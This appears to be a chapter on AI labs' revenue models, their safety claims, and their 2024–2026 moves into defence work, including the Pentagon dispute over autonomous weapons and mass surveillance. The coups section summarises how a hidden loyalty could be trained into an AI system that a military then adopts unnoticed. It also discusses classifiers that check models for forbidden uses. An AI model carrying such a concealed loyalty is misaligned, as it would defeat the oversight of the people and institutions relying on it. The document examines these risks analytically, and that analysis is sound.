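| Input at full price | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Input from storage | None | $0.008 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| One hour of running time | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Total | $0.58 | About $0.43 |

Without storage, the coding session brings in about 24 times as much as the summary, and both could come from the same customer. One reason is that the model keeps no memory between steps, so the software sends it the whole history each time. If an agent takes *n* steps and each adds *k* tokens to the history, the total it reads is:

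k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

With 20 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the agent reads 420,000 tokens, although only 40,000 of them are new. At full price that costs $1.68. Storing the text cuts this to about 28 cents, including the storage fee. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents each ran up a bill of 58 cents, a single request would bring in $580.

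Labs need customers to use more tokens because prices keep falling. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. Opus 5.5 is priced lower, so a customer has to use 3.75 times as many tokens to bring in the same income. Computing costs rise with use, so the extra revenue is not all profit. Charging by the token also gives labs a reason to build agents that run for a long time without stopping to ask a person, which are the hardest to supervise.

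### Subscriptions

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022, added a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, and later introduced plans for businesses. Subscribers pay a fixed price, but each question costs the lab money to answer, so it profits most from those who rarely use the product.

Claude's Pro plan also costs $20 a month, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. Suppose that in a typical exchange, Opus 5.5 reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500. An API customer would pay 1.8 cents for that exchange. If providing it costs Anthropic half as much (an invented figure), the plan breaks even at about 2,200 exchanges a month.

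| Subscriber | Exchanges in a 30-day month | Cost to the lab | Left from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 10 a day | 300 | $2.70 | $17.30 |
| Break-even, about 74 a day | 2,222 | $20.00 | Nothing |
| Heavy, 150 a day | 4,500 | $40.50 | A loss of $20.50 |

The surplus from six light users would cover the losses on five heavy ones, but it also has to pay for everyone who uses the free version, so labs limit use. Anthropic sets weekly limits and, on most plans, five-hour limits, and Pro subscribers pay extra to use Fable. AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026) lists the Max plan at $100 for five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra at $200 for ten times Pro's weekly use. Heavy users therefore get no volume discount. Large companies pay at least $20 a month per employee plus the cost of what they use, so the customer bears the risk of heavy use.

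A high price does not guarantee a profit. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 monthly plan because people used it much more than expected.

In 2024 OpenAI depended mainly on subscriptions. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for the year, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from businesses building on its models. It also expected to lose about $5 billion.

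### Anthropic's business customers and cloud partners

Anthropic sold mainly to businesses. CNBC reported in 2024 that chatbot subscriptions made up about 15 percent of its revenue, with most of the rest coming from API access. Businesses that pay by the token cover the cost of their own heavy use, and Anthropic had far fewer free users to support than OpenAI did. Its emphasis on safety also helps it sell to companies that worry about what an AI system might do to their operations, a concern Fortune (2026) mentions in explaining its products' popularity with companies. But software developers can switch models quickly if a rival's is better.

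Amazon and Google, both much larger companies, helped Anthropic reach these customers. Amazon announced its investment in September 2023, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion the following month. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell Claude through their own cloud services, billing customers directly. They also develop competing models.

Anthropic has less oversight of customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. Amazon, for example, promised its cloud customers not to share their text with the companies that made the models. Anthropic's usage policy still applied to these customers, but it was hard to enforce because Anthropic couldn't see their text.

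By late 2026 Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days by default so that it could monitor for dangerous use. Some businesses want no data kept, so Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors text stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic has relaxed this safeguard to suit its customers, although it still blocks or limits many requests about biology and cybersecurity.

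| Avenue | Income | Control over use | Pressure on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Early, but dependent on one buyer | Weak, because the licensee deals with its own customers | Giving up limits that would cost the licensee money |
| Direct API access | Grows with each customer's use | Strong, because the lab can review applications and cut them off | Releasing better models before customers switch |
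| Sale through another company's cloud | Quick access to large firms | The lab's rules apply, but it may see less | Dependence on suppliers who are also rivals |
| Subscriptions | Steady, less the cost of heavy and free users | Strong, because the lab runs the product | Pleasing users so that they don't cancel |

### Does commercial success serve safety?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some methods for making models safer work only on large ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, says that "commercial success allows us to do research on frontier models" and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

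Some safety research doesn't need a frontier model. Anthropic reported good results from studying the inner workings of small language models, and planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous. The case for large models is stronger when the aim is to check whether a safety method still works as models improve.

It is also hard to tell how much safety research the revenue pays for. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic spent far more than it earned, so investors paid most of its bills, and sales mattered largely because they attracted investors. Some of the research also improves the product. For example, Anthropic counts training a model on people's ratings of its answers as safety research, while acknowledging its economic value.

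The evidence on industry norms is better. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to specific safety measures. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government had asked labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic's revenue was still small, so any influence probably came from having a frontier model rather than from sales. But it could afford that model only because its investors expected sales.

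Critics reply that a lab competing for customers will hurry. In *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak objects that the company hardly discusses incentives, although its founders, funders and staff all have strong reasons to speed up. Anthropic did warn, though, that competitive races could lead companies to release untrustworthy systems. Askell and colleagues write that a wiser civilisation would develop AI under less commercial pressure, but argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. This is a version of the replaceability argument, and Christensen's point about extra bidders applies to it, since another strong competitor may make the others move faster.

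Anthropic's early record supports both sides. It had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, giving up a chance to enter the market before ChatGPT. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between its model and the best public models had narrowed. But in April 2023 TechCrunch quoted a prediction from an Anthropic fundraising document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised that it beat its rivals on most of the common benchmarks.

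### The 2023 board crisis and the 2024 departures

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

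The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company running without its staff and its main supplier of computing. Many employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some may have trusted him, or been angry that the board explained so little.

The evidence is mixed on whether the crisis was a fight between safety and profit, as critics often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the crisis found a breakdown of trust, and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is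 good evidence that a nonprofit board can lose control of a commercial lab, but it does not show that the lab had cut its testing short.

The departures of 2024 bear more directly on safety. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. Sutskever left the same week without making a similar complaint, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

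The best evidence on testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that May, a day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had spent about six months making GPT-4, the model's predecessor, safer. It denied cutting corners on GPT-4o but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In a later report, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, so the rushed tests may not have missed a catastrophic danger, but OpenAI could not have known that when it set the launch date.

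People who leave a company in protest attract more attention than those who stay, and they leave for different reasons. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on safety research, but said that OpenAI had supported such work. Leike also went to Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI to sell models to businesses, so he evidently did not think that selling AI always ruins safety research.

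Labs can also race each other without customers. In 2017, OpenAI relied on donations and was already trying to keep up with Google.

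## AI labs start selling to governments and armed forces, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their early income from consumers and businesses. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Eighteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had agreements with the Pentagon.

### Three companies rewrite their rules

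OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in a general rewrite that it said made the policy "clearer" and "more readable". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change, which OpenAI had not announced. A spokesman, Niko Felix, then said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use.

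The old ban was easy to apply, since any sale to an army broke it. The new one depends largely on what counts as a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting system and deny any part in its weapons, because command and control software is part of the same system. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that OpenAI now seemed to stress legality over safety. Much of what armies do is lawful, but a language model's mistakes could still get civilians killed.

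Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to the company's usage policy, written into contracts with selected agencies, that allow legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples include combating human trafficking and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's grade for models it judged not to add seriously to the risk of catastrophe. According to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards against misuse and how much "independent and democratic oversight" it is under. The last criterion resembles Pettit's test for arbitrary power, although Anthropic applies it in private.

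Google went furthest. After the Maven protests it had published a list of uses it promised to avoid, and on 4 February 2025 it removed that list. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new principles, doesn't mention the removal. When a reporter asked about it, a spokesperson referred to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Google now promises "appropriate human oversight", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and will weigh whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

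| Company and date | What it gave up | What it still prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | The ban on "military and warfare" uses | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property, breaching the security of a system, communications surveillance |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Limits on foreign intelligence analysis, for selected agencies only | Designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations |
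| Google, February 2025 | Its pledges against weapons, surveillance that violates accepted norms, and technology likely to cause overall harm | No military use by name; illegal use of its services, and work inconsistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

*OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the ban on communications surveillance to Verdict. The wording that The Intercept quoted does not include that ban. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* explains that the company had also forbidden all its customers to build systems that infer people's emotions for purposes such as interrogation.

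Google's promise is the weakest of the three, because weighing benefits against risks rules out little in advance, and Google does the weighing itself. OpenAI and Anthropic kept specific bans, but both reserve the right to relax some of their rules by contract. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, applies the same condition to law enforcement. The public rules alone therefore don't show what a particular agency is allowed to do.

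### The first defence deals

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business agreed to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir, whose software had become Maven's main platform, built Claude into its product. Anthropic and Palantir listed uses such as finding patterns in large datasets, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations". According to the forum post *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*, Claude ran in a system approved for information up to "secret", one level below top secret. The companies promised that officials would keep authority over decisions. But an official in a hurry may rely heavily on what the model selects, so the worry about Maven's labels applies here too.

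A month later OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. The two companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help soldiers detect and respond to attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had written that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". Shooting down a drone destroys property, so the deal fits this wording only if the policy has an unstated exception for self-defence.

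Stopping an explosive drone is one of the easiest military uses to justify, since nobody is on board. But the announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning piloted aircraft, among the threats to American forces. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees asked how the company could keep the technology from being used against piloted aircraft.

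In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models built for American national security agencies, some of which were already using them on classified networks. According to Anthropic, these models refused less often when given classified material and were better at handling intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages. Fewer refusals make sense for this customer, because analysts who read secret documents need a model that will discuss them. But Anthropic was now shaping models around what a defence customer wanted, as well as deciding who could use them, and mission drift would be likely to start there.

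### What a $200 million ceiling means

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each award had a "$200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025), which is the most the government may spend under the agreement. Some reports described the ceiling as a payment. For example, CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) stated that the department was "providing the companies with $200 million each".

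The money arrives in stages. Officials first obligate a sum, which commits the government to spending it, and then pay as the company delivers. The Pentagon's June notice of OpenAI's award gave a value of $200 million, of which the department obligated $1,999,998, or about 1 percent, at the start. The department can obligate more if it likes the work, but it doesn't have to.

Even the full $200 million would have been a small sum for these companies. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the agreements as lasting two years, so a company that received the full amount would get $100 million a year. In August 2025 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $5 billion. At that rate the Pentagon could have provided at most about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and the share was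 shrinking as sales to businesses grew, so Anthropic could not have defended the agreement by saying that it needed the money.

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed "other transaction" agreements, which free the Pentagon from most of its usual purchasing rules. Their appeal was that the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition if a prototype succeeds, provided it held a competition for the prototype. Google's sales staff had hoped for similar growth from Maven. Google was now back as a direct supplier, and Kelly (2025), a vice president in its public sector business, wrote of its "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

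Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, explains why AI companies prefer other transaction agreements. An ordinary Pentagon contract starts with a detailed specification and includes many compulsory clauses. An other transaction agreement usually starts with a problem, and the two sides experiment until they have something that works. They also negotiate who owns what. Under the ordinary rules, the government can gain wide rights to software it paid to develop, sometimes including the right to pass it to other companies. Those rules are hard to apply to machine learning, because a company's model changes as it trains on the government's data, and it's hard to say who paid for the improvement.

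A lab can also ask during negotiations for its usage policy to be part of the deal. The Pentagon can likewise insist on its own terms, so the limits on use depend on which side is more willing to go without a deal.

Civilian agencies got even lower prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, announced that OpenAI would supply its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency, and xAI its Grok model for 42 cents.

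These prices don't cover the cost of the computing. At $20 a month for each employee, an agency with 50,000 staff would pay $12 million a year. The labs gave up that income hoping agencies would get used to their products and renew at a normal price. Helping officials process benefit claims is much easier to defend than helping them pick targets, but the discount still makes a lab less independent, because a lab counting on renewals across the whole government has more to lose from a quarrel with any part of it.

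### What executives told Bowne about the Pentagon

Google's retreat from Maven had left the impression that AI companies avoid military work on principle. Andrew Bowne, who was serving in the US military, tested this for his doctoral thesis. He finished it in February 2023, before any of the deals above, and it went online in October 2025. He identified 370 companies in the United States whose AI products a military might use, and 111 of them completed his 73-question survey. He then interviewed 15 executives, chosen from 58 volunteers to cover companies of different sizes, locations and levels of experience with the Pentagon.

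About 65 percent of those surveyed agreed or strongly agreed that their company trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. A similar share were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, and 11 percent were uncomfortable to some degree. Nearly all the interviewees discussed ethics, but none called it an absolute "deal breaker" for working with the Pentagon. One used that phrase about contract clauses giving the government broad rights to the company's software, and several others said they would not sign a contract with such terms.

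Some executives did refuse particular sales on ethical grounds. Several at start-ups would not supply technology for lethal use, even with a human in control. One at a large company was happy to build the equivalent of cars for the military but probably not tanks. His company would sell general tools such as translation and image recognition, and the Pentagon could decide what to run on a drone. This distinction is convenient for the seller, which keeps the income and leaves the worst uses to the customer. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, selling general tools does lower the seller's contribution to a wrong, but a seller who expects them to be used on a drone still bears some of the blame.

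Bowne concluded that paperwork and ownership disputes deter companies from military work more than conscience does. His sample made this result more likely, because he invited only companies with militarily useful products, about 77 percent of the respondents had already worked for the Pentagon, and a quarter got at least 70 percent of their income from it. Companies that objected to such work had little reason to reply, and some executives may have been less frank because Bowne was a military officer. Most of the companies were also small, and Bowne questioned managers, whereas the trouble at Google had started with its engineers. The thesis is therefore good evidence that companies were willing to sell to the military, but weak evidence about labs with a public mission.

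### The argument from democratic advantage

One executive told Bowne that nobody likes war, but if there has to be one, his company would prefer the United States to have the best armed forces. In 2024 the large labs began to make a similar argument publicly. Altman published a version in July, which GZERO Media (2024) summarised as a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI. In October OpenAI wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values "like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google's post of February 2025 contained almost the same sentence, with "equality" instead of "fairness".

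Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument most fully in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to think AI would automatically favour democracy and peace, since it can improve propaganda and surveillance as well as medicine. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, protect its supply chain and deny its rivals advanced chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, even if only temporarily, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped its rivals would eventually do better by joining the coalition than by fighting it.

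Amodei used this reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to explain why Anthropic supplies intelligence and defence agencies in the United States and allied democracies. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human deciding on the particular target, might have legitimate uses in defending a democracy but needed extreme care.

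The conclusion that a careful lab should sell to the military rests on several claims, and it fails if any of them does.

It is plausible but far from certain that a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Amodei can reply that AI is different because it speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a small lead may grow. But armies also have to put the technology to use, and Bowne, who wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI, described the Pentagon as lagging far behind commercial companies.

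*Democracies would use the advantage better than autocracies.* Free elections, courts and a free press give people some means of stopping an abuse, but these institutions can weaken after the sale. The history of Iran's F-14s is an extreme example. Selling to a democracy offers little protection against abuse unless its courts and legislature can find out what its armed forces do with the models. The labs have also been flexible about which countries belong on which side. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but distinguished it from building large data centres there, which he still considered dangerous.

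Selling to the military helps democracies keep their lead mainly by helping armed forces use what the labs have built. A contract to analyse intelligence adds little to the chips, research and commercial income that put American labs ahead. But the military doesn't depend on any one lab for this help. The Pentagon made agreements with four American labs in July 2025, so it would still have had capable models if one of them had refused.

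*A careful seller gets better results than a careless one.* Anthropic has some evidence for this, since it kept its bans on weapons and domestic surveillance when it made exceptions for intelligence work. A careful lab may also notice that a model is too unreliable for a task and warn the customer. But its influence depends on how much the customer wants its product. When four suppliers are available, a refusal by one does less harm to the country, but the customer can also turn to the supplier with the fewest conditions. Anthropic's conditions led to an open conflict with the Pentagon in early 2026.

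These doubts apply more to some sales than others. The argument is strong for intercepting drones or finding weaknesses in a power grid's software before an enemy does, because these uses protect people and do little to help a government control its own citizens. It is much weaker for an agreement that covers whatever the military may want.

### Arms races and coups

Some critics think the entente strategy would make everyone less safe. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the strategy assumes the winner of the race can control what it has built. If nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. Tegmark wanted governments to require proof that such systems can be controlled before anyone builds them, and to compete over more limited tools instead.

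Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. A country that believes its rival is about to gain permanent superiority has reason to sabotage the rival's AI projects before that happens, by hacking them or even attacking data centres. The three did not oppose military AI, and wanted the United States to build more of its own drones and chips.

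Whether a race helps the leader depends on how the other side responds. Suppose, using invented figures, that closer work with the military puts the United States six months further ahead, and that China, alarmed, speeds up by five months. The lead has grown by one month, and China has five months less to make its systems safe. If China was already going as fast as it could, the United States keeps all six months. The truth probably lies between these two cases. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, long before Anthropic or OpenAI had a military customer, so their military sales did not prompt its effort. One lab's pilot project is unlikely to change Chinese policy, but a coalition's declared plan to gain military superiority could.

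The other main reply concerns the democracies themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need to persuade fewer people.

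Davidson and his colleagues described three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system during training, and the military could adopt the system without noticing. Or a small group could have sole access to unmatched abilities in areas such as planning or hacking. They recommended that developers check models for hidden loyalties, that military systems refuse illegal orders, and that legislatures and courts also have access to capable AI.

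A sale to the military could make a coup easier or harder, depending on its terms. Buying from several labs reduces the risk that one person controls every system. Anthropic's offer to Congress and the courts was a small step towards balance between the branches of government, although an office assistant is much less powerful than a model with access to secret intelligence. The models sold in 2025 were far from able to replace an army, so the concern about coups applied less to those sales than to the relationship they began. Amodei also warned that autonomous weapons could let a handful of people command a force without anyone else's cooperation, which is why he wanted tight limits on them.

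### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A seller can enforce limits on surveillance only if it knows what its customer is doing. Microsoft faced this problem in 2025 with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main unit for intercepting communications.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, since 2022. The unit's commander had met Nadella in late 2021 to discuss moving secret material to Azure. People who worked on the project summed up its aim as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to research targets for air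 strikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

In May 2025, after protests by its staff, Microsoft announced that it had investigated and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it ordered a new review with help from an outside law firm. The reviewers did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They looked at Microsoft's own accounts, contracts and emails, which supported parts of the report, including its claims about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

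On 25 September Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. This is strong evidence that a large supplier can cut off services to a military customer even during a war. It also shows that a seller can learn a good deal without reading private data, since it should ask why an interception unit is renting so much storage.

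But Microsoft had held the bills for about three years, and it examined them properly only after journalists had explained what to look for. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Microsoft should have asked those questions before it agreed to the project. The withdrawal may not have reduced the surveillance much. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

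An AI lab could easily know less than Microsoft did about how customers use its product. When Claude runs inside Palantir's software on a classified network, Palantir deals with the customer, and an employee who leaks what happens there risks prison. The lab could ask for reports on how agencies use the model, send staff with security clearances to check, or train the model to refuse certain requests. But the customer would have to agree to the reports and checks, and if it dislikes the refusals, it can ask for a version without them.

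## The dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, January to March 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that no AI supplier should restrict lawful military uses of its models. By March it had broken with Anthropic and signed a new agreement with OpenAI.

### From the January order to OpenAI's agreement

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) told its staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the seller. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, AI would have to meet only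 the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them on military tasks. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend.

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February but did not settle the dispute. Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to give up the two exceptions. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from specified government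 systems and contracts. It had also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They can be consistent, because a customer who depends on a product has good reason to fear a supplier who can restrict it. But a government that thought Claude itself was unsafe would be very unlikely to try to force Anthropic to supply more of it.

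Amodei added that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. If so, the two sides were arguing about what the Pentagon might want later and who would decide.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February and published some of the clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Critics found the terms vague, and Altman announced additions on 2 March (The Intercept, 2026). On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter confirming its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

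### The two labs' terms

The table compares Anthropic's exceptions, as Amodei described them in a public statement, with extracts that OpenAI published from its contract.

| Term | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Broad military and intelligence use, apart from two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", within the limits below |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with bought personal data |
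| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | No use by the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), without a new agreement |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now; partially autonomous ones are acceptable | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
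| Other automated decisions | No separate exception | No high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules |
| Who interprets the limits | Amodei named no arbiter | The published clauses name no arbiter; OpenAI runs its own safety checks |
| Breach | Amodei named no remedy | OpenAI can end the contract |

Anthropic's exceptions apply even to uses that the law permits, whereas OpenAI's original limits mostly repeated the law. OpenAI's first surveillance clause barred the Pentagon from using the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and orders listed in the same passage. The clause arguably still permitted monitoring that those authorities allowed. The wording added on 2 March goes further because it forbids tracking Americans with personal data that the government has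 bought, even though the law often allows such tracking.

OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as of signing, so a later change in law or policy would not weaken its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The contract cites one Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates. A court could read those phrases to mean the law and policy in force at the time of use.

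OpenAI relies more on engineering than on legal wording. Its models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work with the Pentagon. These measures give OpenAI a better chance of noticing a breach than a written promise would. But a classifier may not be able to detect the purpose of a request. For example, a request to summarise the movements of a thousand phones looks much the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters.

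The only remedy OpenAI has mentioned for a breach is ending the contract. That would be risky with a customer that had just threatened another supplier for insisting on conditions. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's agreement may well have better checks during use, but Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons is broader.

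### How lawful purchases can become mass surveillance

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. The case concerned records that the state forces a company to hand over. Agencies can also buy similar records, and some maintain that they need no warrant to do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as covering the phone location data it bought. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. Under the Pentagon's manual for its intelligence staff, information counts as publicly available if the public can buy it.

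The data often comes from an ordinary phone app, such as a game or a weather app. The app records the phone's location and attaches an advertising number instead of a name. It passes the record to advertising companies and data brokers, and the brokers sell such records in bulk. Leaving out the name protects people very little, because a phone that is at the same house every night probably belongs to someone who lives there. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of location records for 1.5 million phone users and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

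To turn these records into a profile, someone has to match the phone to an address, the address to a name, and the name to purchases, web browsing and social media. The work used to take so long that agencies could do it for only a few people. A language model can do much of the matching and then summarise a person's friends, religion, health and politics.

If the file on one person runs to 50,000 tokens and the model writes a 1,000-token summary, each profile costs 22 cents at Anthropic's October 2026 prices for Opus 5.5, and a million cost $220,000. An analyst who spent four hours on each profile would need about 2,000 working years to write a million. The file size and the analyst's speed are invented, but the difference is so large that better estimates would hardly change the point.

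Each purchase and match could be lawful, and most people would still call the result mass surveillance. Amodei made this argument in February, writing that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Nissenbaum's test of privacy supports his argument, since people who let an app check the local weather have not agreed to give an army a record of their lives.

According to OpenAI, the government said that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But US law has no general definition of mass surveillance, so an official could sincerely deny that the Pentagon does it while the department searches records it has bought on millions of people. If the Pentagon had no interest in such searches, it would have lost little from an explicit ban.

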